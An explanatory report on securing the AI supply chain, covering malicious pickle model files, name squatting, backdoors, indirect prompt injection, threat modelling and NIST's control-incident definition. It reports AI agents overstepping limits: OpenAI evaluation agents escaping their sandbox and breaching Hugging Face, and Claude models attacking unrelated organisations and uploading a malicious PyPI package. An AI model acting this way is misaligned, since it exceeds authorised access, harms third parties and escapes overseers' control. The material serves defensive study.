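# Securing the AI supply chain and running AI systems in the enterprise

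## What an enterprise AI system is made of and where it can be attacked

An enterprise AI system is business software that relies on a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks, hospitals and government offices use such systems to sort documents, answer customers and write code. Few of them build the whole system themselves. They take a model from one supplier, data from another and many software packages from people they have never met, then connect the result to their own records. The AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, tools and services that come from others, along with the channels that deliver them. An organisation's AI portfolio is everything of this kind that it builds, buys or lets its staff use. An attacker may want the AI itself or may use it to reach something else.

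An imaginary insurer has three such systems. Its claims classifier marks each incoming claim as routine or as needing a human adjuster. The insurer's data team made the classifier by downloading a model that anyone may copy and training it further on old claims. A customer assistant on the insurer's website looks up policy documents and passes them to a model that another company runs. The insurer's programmers use a coding agent that can change source code and run commands on their machines. Several programmers have added extensions written by strangers to teach the agent new tasks.

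### The parts

In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and its partners, agencies from eight countries in all, released *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance sorts the AI supply chain into five groups: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

A model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chat assistants, has billions of weights and uses them only to compute which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, given the text so far. Some publishers release their weights for anyone to download. A company can then train the model further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The result may be a complete new set of weights or an adapter,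 a small extra file that modifies the original. The insurer's classifier therefore depends on two sets of training data, the insurer's old claims and the original publisher's data, which the insurer will probably never see.

People share most open models through websites called hubs. The largest, Hugging Face, has over two million models, according to Ian Swanson, a security executive, in Palo Alto Networks' podcast *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026). To run a model, a company also needs serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests over a network. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp among the common choices. They describe this software as young and often run by small teams with little security expertise, who sometimes leave it open to the internet. If a server has no password,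 strangers can use its expensive processors for free and possibly copy or alter the model.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, includes a diagram of an LLM surrounded by tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Tools are functions such as searching a database or sending an email. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which a server lists each tool with its name, a plain-language description and its input format. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that tells an agent how to do a task. The extensions on the insurer's programming machines are skills.

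The system also has credentials, which are the keys and tokens one program uses to prove to another that it may act. They determine how much damage an attack can do. An assistant with no credentials can say something embarrassing, but one with a token for the insurer's email system can also write to every customer.

### From download to production

Attackers can target an AI system before deployment, through a component that will go into it, or at runtime, through what the system reads. Runtime is the period in which a deployed model or agent handles requests and acts. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It classes data poisoning, the planting of bad examples, as a threat during training, and prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, as a threat to systems already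 in use.

The claims classifier began with an engineer searching a hub, where the first risk is a model published under a misleading name. Swanson describes a model falsely presented as the work of a well-known health-care company. It was downloaded tens of thousands of times and was designed to steal the cloud credentials of anyone who loaded it. Swanson's employer sells scanners for this problem, and the download figure is hard to check because the account names neither the model nor the company. However, attackers have long used the same trick with ordinary software packages.

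Next the engineer loads the files. This involves deserialisation, which turns a stored file back into program objects, and in some formats that step can run code. A file in one of these formats can therefore carry a conventional malicious program, regardless of how well the model sorts claims.

NCSC-NZ recommends checks before anything from outside reaches production. Staff keep external data on an isolated machine and scan it there. They compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, with the one the publisher gives. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but it can't show what happened before the publisher released it. Staff then test the model's performance, and only after that do they enter that exact version in a registry of approved models. The agencies also want an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components and their origins.

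Fine-tuning on old claims makes the claimants who wrote them suppliers of training data, though the insurer may not think of them that way. Someone who gets enough examples into the training set might teach the classifier a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, the classifier could learn to label any claim containing a certain odd phrase as routine. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor defence because a model with a backdoor performs normally on claims without the trigger.

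Finally, the insurer's staff put the classifier into serving software, with credentials to read the claims queue and write a label. If somebody planted a backdoor, it starts to matter only now. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) identifies backdoors in predictive models like this one as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. So "before deployment" and "at runtime" describe the stage at which an attacker gets in, though the damage can come much later.

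### From question to tool call

A customer asks the assistant why the insurer paid only half of a claim for water damage. The hosted model has no information about the claim, so the insurer's application first has to build a prompt. The prompt starts with the insurer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the customer's question. The application then searches the document store and adds passages that look relevant, such as a clause from the policy and the plumber's report. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, the application adds descriptions of the assistant's two tools, one for looking up a claim and one for sending an email, and submits the full prompt to the model's provider.

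The model may return an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function, with the function's name and inputs in a fixed format. The insurer's application, not the model, runs the function, using the insurer's credentials. It then adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, repeating the process until the model produces a reply for the customer. By the definition above, this makes the assistant an agent, though a narrow one. The coding agent goes through the same loop, but one of its tools is a command line, so a tool call can be almost any command the programmer could type.

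The plumber's report comes from outside the insurer, but the model reads it in the same stretch of text as the insurer's instructions. If the report contains an instruction aimed at the model, the model may follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in content the model reads rather than being typed by the user, as in direct prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. That attack wastes an interview, but the insurer's assistant has an email tool, so the same weakness could lead it to send a stranger's claim file to the plumber.

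Tool results enter the prompt in the same way. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that an agent should trust the developer most, then the operator, then the user, and the surrounding environment least. Most agent software in effect treats content from the environment as trustworthy, and Chu traces every attack on tool use in a corpus of 116 papers to this mistake. Chu sorted the papers alone, so that finding may be overstated. The survey also describes a slower variant, in which a hostile document leaves something in an agent's long-term memory and the harm follows weeks later in an unrelated session, so neither session alone contains evidence of the whole attack.

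### What AI adds to ordinary software security

Much of this work is familiar to security teams. NIST points out that AI is software and inherits software's weaknesses, and ASD's ACSC advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks. An insurer that patches its servers and guards its keys has made a real start. But two things have no close equivalent in its security team's current work.

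A model's behaviour sits in its weights, which no one can read as code. A reviewer who distrusts a software package can search the source code for the harmful line, but weights are an enormous quantity of numbers, and a backdoor among them looks like the rest. Scanners can find malicious code packed into a model file, but NIST says that detecting a poisoned model takes new approaches, and the ones it lists, such as searching the model's internals for features that correspond to a trigger, are still proposals. Yang and colleagues observe that one can't write a text-matching rule to decide whether a model will give way to a hostile prompt. Testers have to try many prompts and count how often the model gives way.

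Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, found signs of this difficulty in developers' reports to each other. They gathered about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and trained a classifier that identified 312,868 as being about security. They then analysed a sample of 753 posts by hand and found that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. The 312,868 figure is rough because the classifier's test set had only 100 posts, 18 of them about security. The finding about fixes seems more reliable because it rests on close reading, but it covers only problems that developers noticed, so it would miss a well-made backdoor.

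The other addition is that instructions and data share one channel. Telephone networks once had this flaw. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how control signals travelled on the same line as the voice, which let callers whistle commands to the switch until a redesign in the 1980s separated the two. SQL injection exploits a similar flaw in database applications, where text that someone types into a web form becomes part of a command to the database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as part of the command.

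An LLM has no separate channel to move the instructions to. NIST calls this "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. The model only predicts the next token, and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark which passages are data, or train the model to prioritize real instructions, and both may help, but neither changes how the underlying technology works. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has. The two sources agree on the cause, but David C's warning is more useful for deciding what to do, since a company that expects a patch will leave the email tool switched on while it waits.

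### Threat models

No insurer can guard all these entrances equally well, so it has to choose which to prioritise. A threat model informs that choice by giving a structured account of how a particular system could be harmed. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, organises the work around plain questions, including "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?". A useful answer to the second question covers what the organisation is protecting, who might attack it, what the attacker can reach, what the attacker wants, and where data or requests pass between parts of the system with different levels of trust. Here is one threat for each of the insurer's systems.

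| | Claims classifier | Customer assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer protects | Correct sorting of claims | Customers' records | Source code, and credentials on programmers' machines |
| Who attacks | A fraud ring | A dishonest repairer | The author of a skill |
| What the attacker can reach | The wording of claims, some of which become training data | Reports that the assistant retrieves | The instructions and code in the skill |
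| What the attacker wants | Payment without a human check | Strangers' claim files | Keys to use or sell |
| Where trust changes hands | Old claims enter the training set | Retrieved text enters the prompt; a tool call reaches the email system | A programmer installs the skill; a command reaches the machine |

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* counts models and training data among the assets to protect, along with less tangible ones such as customer trust. Attackers can also be insiders. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an employee without special rights asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

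AI systems differ most in what an attacker can reach. NIST distinguishes attackers who control some training data, those who can change the model itself, those who can edit documents the model will read, and those who can only send it queries. The fraud ring attacks the system without touching the weights. NIST keeps the traditional attacker goals of making a system unavailable, making it misbehave and extracting private information. For generative AI, it adds the goal of getting around the owner's restrictions on use. It helps to separate goals from methods, because one method can serve different goals. The repairer, for example, could use prompt injection to steal files or to get an invoice approved.

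The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out. Microsoft defines a trust boundary as a line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, and its examples are mostly technical, such as the line between the public internet and a private network. In an agent, the boundary can fall within a single paragraph, between the insurer's words and the plumber's. It can also shift without anyone deciding to move it. ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical example that builds on ordinary administrative habits. A procurement agent has broad access to payments and contracts, nobody reviews its permissions after launch, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, while the logs show a trusted agent working normally.

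Every threat model also rests on assumptions, and Microsoft recommends checking that they hold and asking what follows if they don't. One of its examples is the assumption that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code. If that is false for the claims classifier, someone else is already running programs on the insurer's servers, which is a more serious problem than the fraud ring. A threat model goes out of date when the system changes, even if the AI model's weights stay the same. An assistant that can only look up claims can leak a record only to the person in the chat. Once the insurer adds the email tool, the assistant can leak the record to any email address.

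## AI as the target of an attack and AI as its source

When a repairer's hidden instruction makes the insurer's assistant email out a stranger's claim file, the assistant is both the target of an attack and the source of harm to a customer. AI is an asset when an attacker wants to steal, corrupt or disable it, and an attack vector when harm reaches other systems through it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for NIST, similarly treats AI as the object of an attack on its security and the subject of harm that comes from its misuse or malfunction. The second category combines misuse, which has a culprit, with malfunction, which may not. Four cases are easier to work with, because each leaves different evidence and needs different people to act.

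### Four cases

Theft and corruption of the AI itself are the most familiar threats. The insurer is protecting the claims classifier's weights, its training data and the correctness of the labels. Raunak and Cihon's working definition covers anything that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and their examples include model theft, data poisoning and a compromised supplier. The evidence is mostly in file records, such as a hash that no longer matches the approved version or an unexplained download of the weights. The insurer's security team has to respond along with the data team, which can retrain the classifier or go back to an earlier version. The publisher has to warn everyone else who downloaded the same file.

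A hijacked AI system may itself be undamaged. The repairer uses the assistant's access without changing its weights, so the insurer has to protect everything the assistant's credentials can reach. The evidence consists of the text that carried the instruction and the record of the tool call that followed, and many companies would struggle to produce both. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop at which participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection. They also doubted that isolating one machine would contain a hijacked agent, because the agent works through several connected services. The insurer has to act first, by revoking the assistant's credentials. However, the model's provider and the cloud company may each hold part of the record, and participants called for contracts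 that specify in advance who must notify whom.

An outside attacker who uses AI as a tool can harm a company that has no AI at all. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, makes this point about NIST's main guide to incident response, which doesn't presume that the defender has adopted AI. The company needs to protect everything it protected before. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports one documented example. In August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and its partners warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to probe Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. The warning is evidence of reconnaissance, not damage. It is unusual in identifying the scripts as AI-generated, because victims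 can see in their logs which commands arrived but seldom what wrote them. The company's ordinary security team responds to such attacks, and the NSA gives it standard advice, which is to keep an inventory of the network, install patches and require more than a password. If the attacker used a hosted model, its provider can close the account.

Finally, an agent can do harm that no one instructed. Suppose a programmer asks the insurer's coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent finds a colleague's key and uses it to change a server outside its task. The insurer is protecting both the limits it set and any systems beyond them, some of which belong to other people. Investigators have to show that no one instructed the harm, so they need the task, the agent's full transcript and everything the agent read. A hostile instruction in any of it would make this a hijacking. The operator, the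 organisation running the agent, must respond first because it can stop the agent. The owner of the damaged system may not know that anything happened. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, it found three incidents in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed until it told them.

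### Secure, Defend and Thwart

NIST divides the subject differently, and security teams are likely to see its division in official guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk and adds what AI changes under each heading, sorting the additions into three focus areas.

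Secure means protecting the AI that an organisation uses, including the systems themselves, their supply chains, and the other data and systems they rely on. The draft's examples include insurers that use AI to set premiums. Defend means using AI in security work, for instance to pick the serious alerts out of thousands or to suggest what to do during an attack. It also covers the new risks of relying on AI for this work. Thwart means withstanding attackers who use AI. According to the draft, such attacks differ from others in their speed, their scale, how easily people can launch them, and how they adapt, and many are likely to go undetected until defenders understand them better.

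The areas overlap on purpose. An AI tool that sorts the insurer's alerts belongs under Defend, but someone could poison or hijack it, so it needs the protections under Secure as well. What a company learns about attackers under Thwart should change how it secures its own systems.

Stolen, corrupted and hijacked AI all fit under Secure, and the outsider with an AI tool fits under Thwart. The coding agent that misuses a colleague's key fits less well because no adversary is involved. Thwart covers only adversaries, and although Secure comes closer, the draft describes it mainly in terms of weaknesses that an attacker could use. A company that plans around the three headings should therefore add harm that nobody told the AI to cause, or it may find that no team is responsible for it.

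These headings could still change, because the text is an initial preliminary draft. Megas and colleagues published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held a workshop that January to inform the next version, and participants said AI terms need to be consistent. In March 2026 NIST's document history listed only the December draft, and there seems to be no later one. NIST has taken up uninstructed harm elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guide, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

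### The October 2026 definition

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads US civilian cyber defence, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document's title uses "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov. The agencies' main new term is "SI control incident".

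As the National Law Review sets out the definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or keep humans in oversight. The agencies contrast this kind of incident, in which the AI system is the source, with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The agencies accept that one event can be both, as when a runaway agent breaks into another company's system.

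Under the definition, a control incident need not cause damage. An agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing else could still have caused one, and the agencies use a separate term, "near-miss", for events that only risked becoming control incidents. Any harm also need not involve computers. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of machinery. But if the insurer lets its coding agent delete old databases and the agent deletes the wrong one, the agent may not have broken any limit. That would be a malfunction, perhaps a costly one, but not clearly a control incident.

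The key word is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor, in the document's words, "any adversarial source" directed the action. Actions that come from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor therefore count as instructed. If the repairer's report makes the assistant send out a claim file, the insurer has a cybersecurity incident, and the agencies would not treat the assistant's behaviour as the primary cause. The case of the coding agent with the borrowed key is a control incident, provided the agent had not read an instruction to take the key.

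TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. That complaint seems overstated, because existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents still covers a hijacked assistant. The article's other criticisms are stronger. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but most victims in recent incidents did neither. The practices also list the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network as layers to monitor, but omit accounts and access tokens, which a deployed agent uses for most of its work. The agencies do tell operators to restrict access and to revoke credentials after an incident, so the gap is in detection.

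Anthropic's three incidents show how hard it can be to decide whether an attack was "uninstructed". SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* describes how a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet during hacking exercises. One model confused a fictional company in its exercise with a real one that had the same web domain, and got into a database with several hundred rows of information. The operator had asked for an attack, but the model attacked the wrong company. Another model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one organisation's application, then stopped once it worked out that the system was real and unrelated to the test. Anthropic blamed the infrastructure, which is a fair explanation for the mistaken domain. The scan is harder to excuse, though how far it exceeded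 the task depends on what the exercise allowed.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The clearest example of AI as the source of an attack came in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could really do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that from 8 July agents exploited a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages and got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

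The agents were still trying to pass the test, and Hugging Face, the model hub, looked like it might host useful material. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The next day agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its live servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and that agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

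Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. By OpenAI's count, agents still ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained live credentials, rows from private datasets and a large private file from a user's account. Outside Hugging Face, they used someone's account at another company to store stolen credentials and attack files, and took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service.

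The intrusion could have done more damage to the wider AI supply chain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the intruders got in through a malicious dataset, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI-based monitoring. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't yet know which model was behind the agents, and wrote that the attacker might be using either a hosted model or an open one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert in OpenAI's research systems set off a separate investigation, and a day later the two companies found they had been looking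 at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI then shut down the evaluation, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI took a week or more after the first problematic behaviour to recognise the agents as its own. OpenAI's later report suggests the delay was considerably longer. Agents in training runs had reached the internet without permission in May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

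This was a control incident for OpenAI on any reading of the October definition, because the agents broke through explicit limits and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face, whose systems were the target, had a cybersecurity incident. It could block access to its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents.

### A malicious package from an Anthropic test

The remaining one of Anthropic's three incidents reached the software supply chain. SecurityInfoWatch reports that a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, on the mistaken assumption that it was still inside the exercise. Several systems downloaded the package before PyPI removed it, and SC Media reports that real machines ran it.

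The misconfiguration had left the internet open, so this agent did not have to bypass any barrier to reach it. Whether the event counts as a control incident therefore depends on how one reads the word "implicit" in the agencies' definition, and on how far the task authorized attacks. It seems reasonable to assume that any test implicitly forbids attacking third parties. However, TechRadar notes that the models' instructions described an offline simulation, so this agent had little reason to think that third parties were involved.

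For a company that installed the package, the event would be an attack on its supply chain, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### When an agent is both target and source

Once agents are common, the distinction between target and source doesn't work as a label for whole incidents. The insurer's hijacked assistant is both within one conversation, and a single label for its leak would leave out either the repairer's attack or the customer's loss.

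It is a weaker objection when each step is classified separately. Nelson describes AI as having "event-specific roles" in an incident, where it can be the victim, a deceiver, or a force-multiplier for either the attacker or the defender. The assistant is the target when the repairer's report enters its prompt, and the remedy is for the insurer to limit what it can read. It becomes the source when it sends the email, which the insurer can address by limiting what it can send. The same method works for the July intrusion, which included an attack by the agents on OpenAI's own test systems.

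| Step | Role of AI | What was attacked | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave the test environment | Source | OpenAI's limits on the test | OpenAI |
| Agents run commands on live servers | Source | Hugging Face's systems and its users' data | Hugging Face on its servers; OpenAI by stopping the agents |
| Agents swap a trusted file in OpenAI's software cache for their own | Source, with an AI evaluation system as the target | OpenAI's supply of test software | OpenAI, which found no sign that anything had run the file |
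| Hugging Face uses AI to sort alerts | Tool of the defender | Nothing | Hugging Face |

The method needs good records, which may not be kept long enough. The TechRadar article points out that OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation that hears so late has less than a week to save its evidence. The cause also tends to become clear late. For days Hugging Face could not have known whether anyone had instructed the agents in its systems, but it still had to revoke credentials and rebuild servers. So a company shouldn't make its first response depend on whether an action was instructed. That question matters more afterwards, when someone decides whether to block a hostile document, retrain a model or narrow an agent's permissions.

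Agents that give each other instructions are a harder problem. Many of OpenAI's agents acted on messages from other agents, which arguably "instructed" them. Since the October definition covers one or more agents, it makes sense to treat a group under one operator as a unit and ask whether anyone outside it gave the order. This works less well when the agents belong to different companies. If the insurer's assistant read and obeyed a message left by another firm's runaway agent, the event would look like prompt injection in the insurer's logs, though no person had planned an attack. The insurer would have a hijacked assistant, while the other firm would have a control incident. Each would have to contain its own agent, and the other firm would also have to tell the insurer where the message came from.

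## Malicious code in model files

The insurer's claims classifier began as a file on a model hub, and loading that file was the first step that could have run a stranger's code on the insurer's machines. The weak point is deserialisation, because the format Python programmers have traditionally used for models lets whoever writes the file choose functions for Python to call during loading.

### How loading a model runs code

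That format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025) that a pickle file consists of instructions, which an interpreter inside Python carries out in order while keeping half-built objects on a stack. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Another names a function or class from any library on the machine, and the interpreter imports it. Another takes the function and its inputs off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. When the interpreter reaches the stop instruction, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

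Harmless models use this feature too, because some objects are hard to store as plain values. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a grid of numbers whose contents sit in a separate file. When Python saves the grid, it records the filename and the name of a function that can read the file. When someone loads the model, Python calls that function to recover the grid.

However, pickle doesn't check that the functions a file specifies have anything to do with models. An attacker can specify the function that passes commands to the operating system, with a command as its input, and Python will call it when the file is loaded. Loading can still produce a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

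The attacker's code runs with the same rights as the program that loaded the model. On the insurer's systems, that could include access to old claims, cloud keys and the internal network. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a file uploaded to Hugging Face in March 2026 that posed as Qwen2, an open language model. The file was about 10 kilobytes, while the real weights would have been about 300 megabytes. Loading it connected the machine to a remote attacker and gave the attacker a command line. The file had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners caught it. The number of victims is unknown because the download count doesn't show how many people loaded the file. Another upload, which imitated an adapter, collected the machine's account list and environment variables (settings where programs often keep keys) and sent them to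 outside servers.

Malicious code can also run after a model has loaded. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, and 19 of them acted only when someone used the model. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. Real attacks seem to be rare, but a single one can expose all the credentials on a company machine.

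### Formats that store only numbers

The simplest defence is to use a file format with no instruction for calling functions. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's weights and has passed independent security audits. GGUF, a format popular for large language models, has no known dangerous operations. Both formats prevent the attack described above, but neither protects against behaviour that someone has trained into the weights.

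Adoption of safer formats is uneven. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in 9.3% of about 10,000 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Kellas and colleagues judged formats by file extension alone while Qin and colleagues checked the doubtful files. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that new projects are moving away from pickle while people keep downloading older projects that use it. Projects that convert to SafeTensors often keep the pickle file too, so an engineer can choose a repository that offers SafeTensors and still load the pickle file.

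To run a model, software needs both its weights and a description of its layers and how they connect. If the weights file omits this structure, the user has to get it from somewhere else. Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that lets a repository supply its own Python code to define the structure. With that setting on, storing the weights in SafeTensors offers little protection, because malicious code can arrive separately in the repository's Python files.

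Other formats describe the model's structure in a configuration file. Keras, a popular framework for building models, uses JSON, a plain-text format. A loader turns that text into Python objects, and one type of Keras layer can carry compiled Python code inside its description. Keras's "safe mode", on by default, refuses such layers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined loading methods advertised as secure and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model run any code its author chose. They included the first officially catalogued flaws in Keras's safe mode. In the paper's survey, practitioners tended to trust settings with reassuring names, which makes such flaws more dangerous.

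Attackers can also exploit a framework's ordinary functions. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of the framework's operations, some of which can read files or use the network. Digregorio and colleagues classify code execution in this format as possible by design, even though it contains no pickle. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used the format, so pickle is the more urgent problem for most companies.

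### How a bad file gets chosen

These attacks work only if somebody chooses the attacker's file. The easiest way to bring that about is name squatting, which means registering a name that resembles or exactly matches a known organisation's. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes how attackers brought the practice to Hugging Face from public libraries of software packages. The fake health-care model that Swanson described is an example, and the malware that Ali and Case found was disguised as Qwen2, MiniLM and Llama models.

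A careful engineer can spot a misspelt name, but an abandoned name that someone else has reused is much harder to notice. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that when an author deletes an account, someone else can register the same name. The new owner can then upload a different model at the old address. Suppose a script at the insurer fetches the classifier's base model by name every month. If the publisher deletes its account and a stranger takes the name, the next run downloads the stranger's file, even though nobody at the insurer has changed anything or made a mistake.

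SecurityWeek reports that the same attack works on models whose owners have moved to a new account name. Unit 42 warned that the attack can also affect cloud providers' own model catalogues, and notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. It said the core problem remained for any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

Developers can guard against a substituted model by requesting an exact version. Nguyen, Le and Babar note in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that Hugging Face advises developers to specify a commit hash, which identifies the repository's contents at one moment. Someone who takes over the repository's name can't match that hash with different contents, so the download fails instead of delivering a substitute. Keeping an internal copy also works, but neither measure helps if the original file was malicious.

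### Scanners, sandboxes and restricted loaders

A static scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. Most scanners list the functions the file names and compare them with a denylist of dangerous ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, typically scans a file in a fraction of a second.

Python libraries contain so many functions that can run code indirectly that no denylist is complete, but a longer list also flags functions that harmless models need. One of these functions looks up part of an object by name, and many image-recognition models from the YOLO family use it. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all 21 were benign and most were YOLO models. In the same study, PickleScan wrongly flagged a quarter of the benign files it scanned.

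Sandboxed loading looks for harmful behaviour, so it doesn't need the list of names. The tester loads the model on an isolated machine and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another computer. Ali and Case built a tool that does this, ModelShield, which also runs the model on made-up input. It checks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a private key and then sending out a similar amount of data. This takes about 12 seconds for a typical model. The main weakness is that the tester sees only what the file does during the test. If malicious code needs a missing package or a different operating system, it will do nothing and the model will look clean.

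A restricted loader checks a model file as it is loaded for use, replacing the usual pickle interpreter with one that blocks any function not on an allowlist. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, has had such a loader since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. An unfamiliar function now causes an error, whereas a scanner with a denylist would let it through.

But the loader also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would reject. Some library maintainers therefore disable the loader. The language library flair does this, and one of its models has been downloaded over a million times. Anyone considering that model sees a warning from Hugging Face's scanner about suspicious imports. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions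 and the library's source code to confirm that it was harmless, which few users will do.

### PickleBall's policies for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to write a better allowlist by working out what each library's models need. It starts from the library's source code and the class that defines the model. If the class has its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall permits that function and examines the types of its inputs. Otherwise it permits the class and examines the types of the parts inside it. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. PickleBall doesn't need the program that trained the model, which publishers seldom release.

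PickleBall produces a policy that separately lists what a file may import and what it may call. For flair, the policy allows 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. If a file refers to something outside the policy, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Many flair models contain unneeded training records, and the placeholders let these models load anyway.

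Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), which gave the same outputs as under ordinary pickle, and blocked all the malicious models. It usually added less than half a millisecond to loading time.

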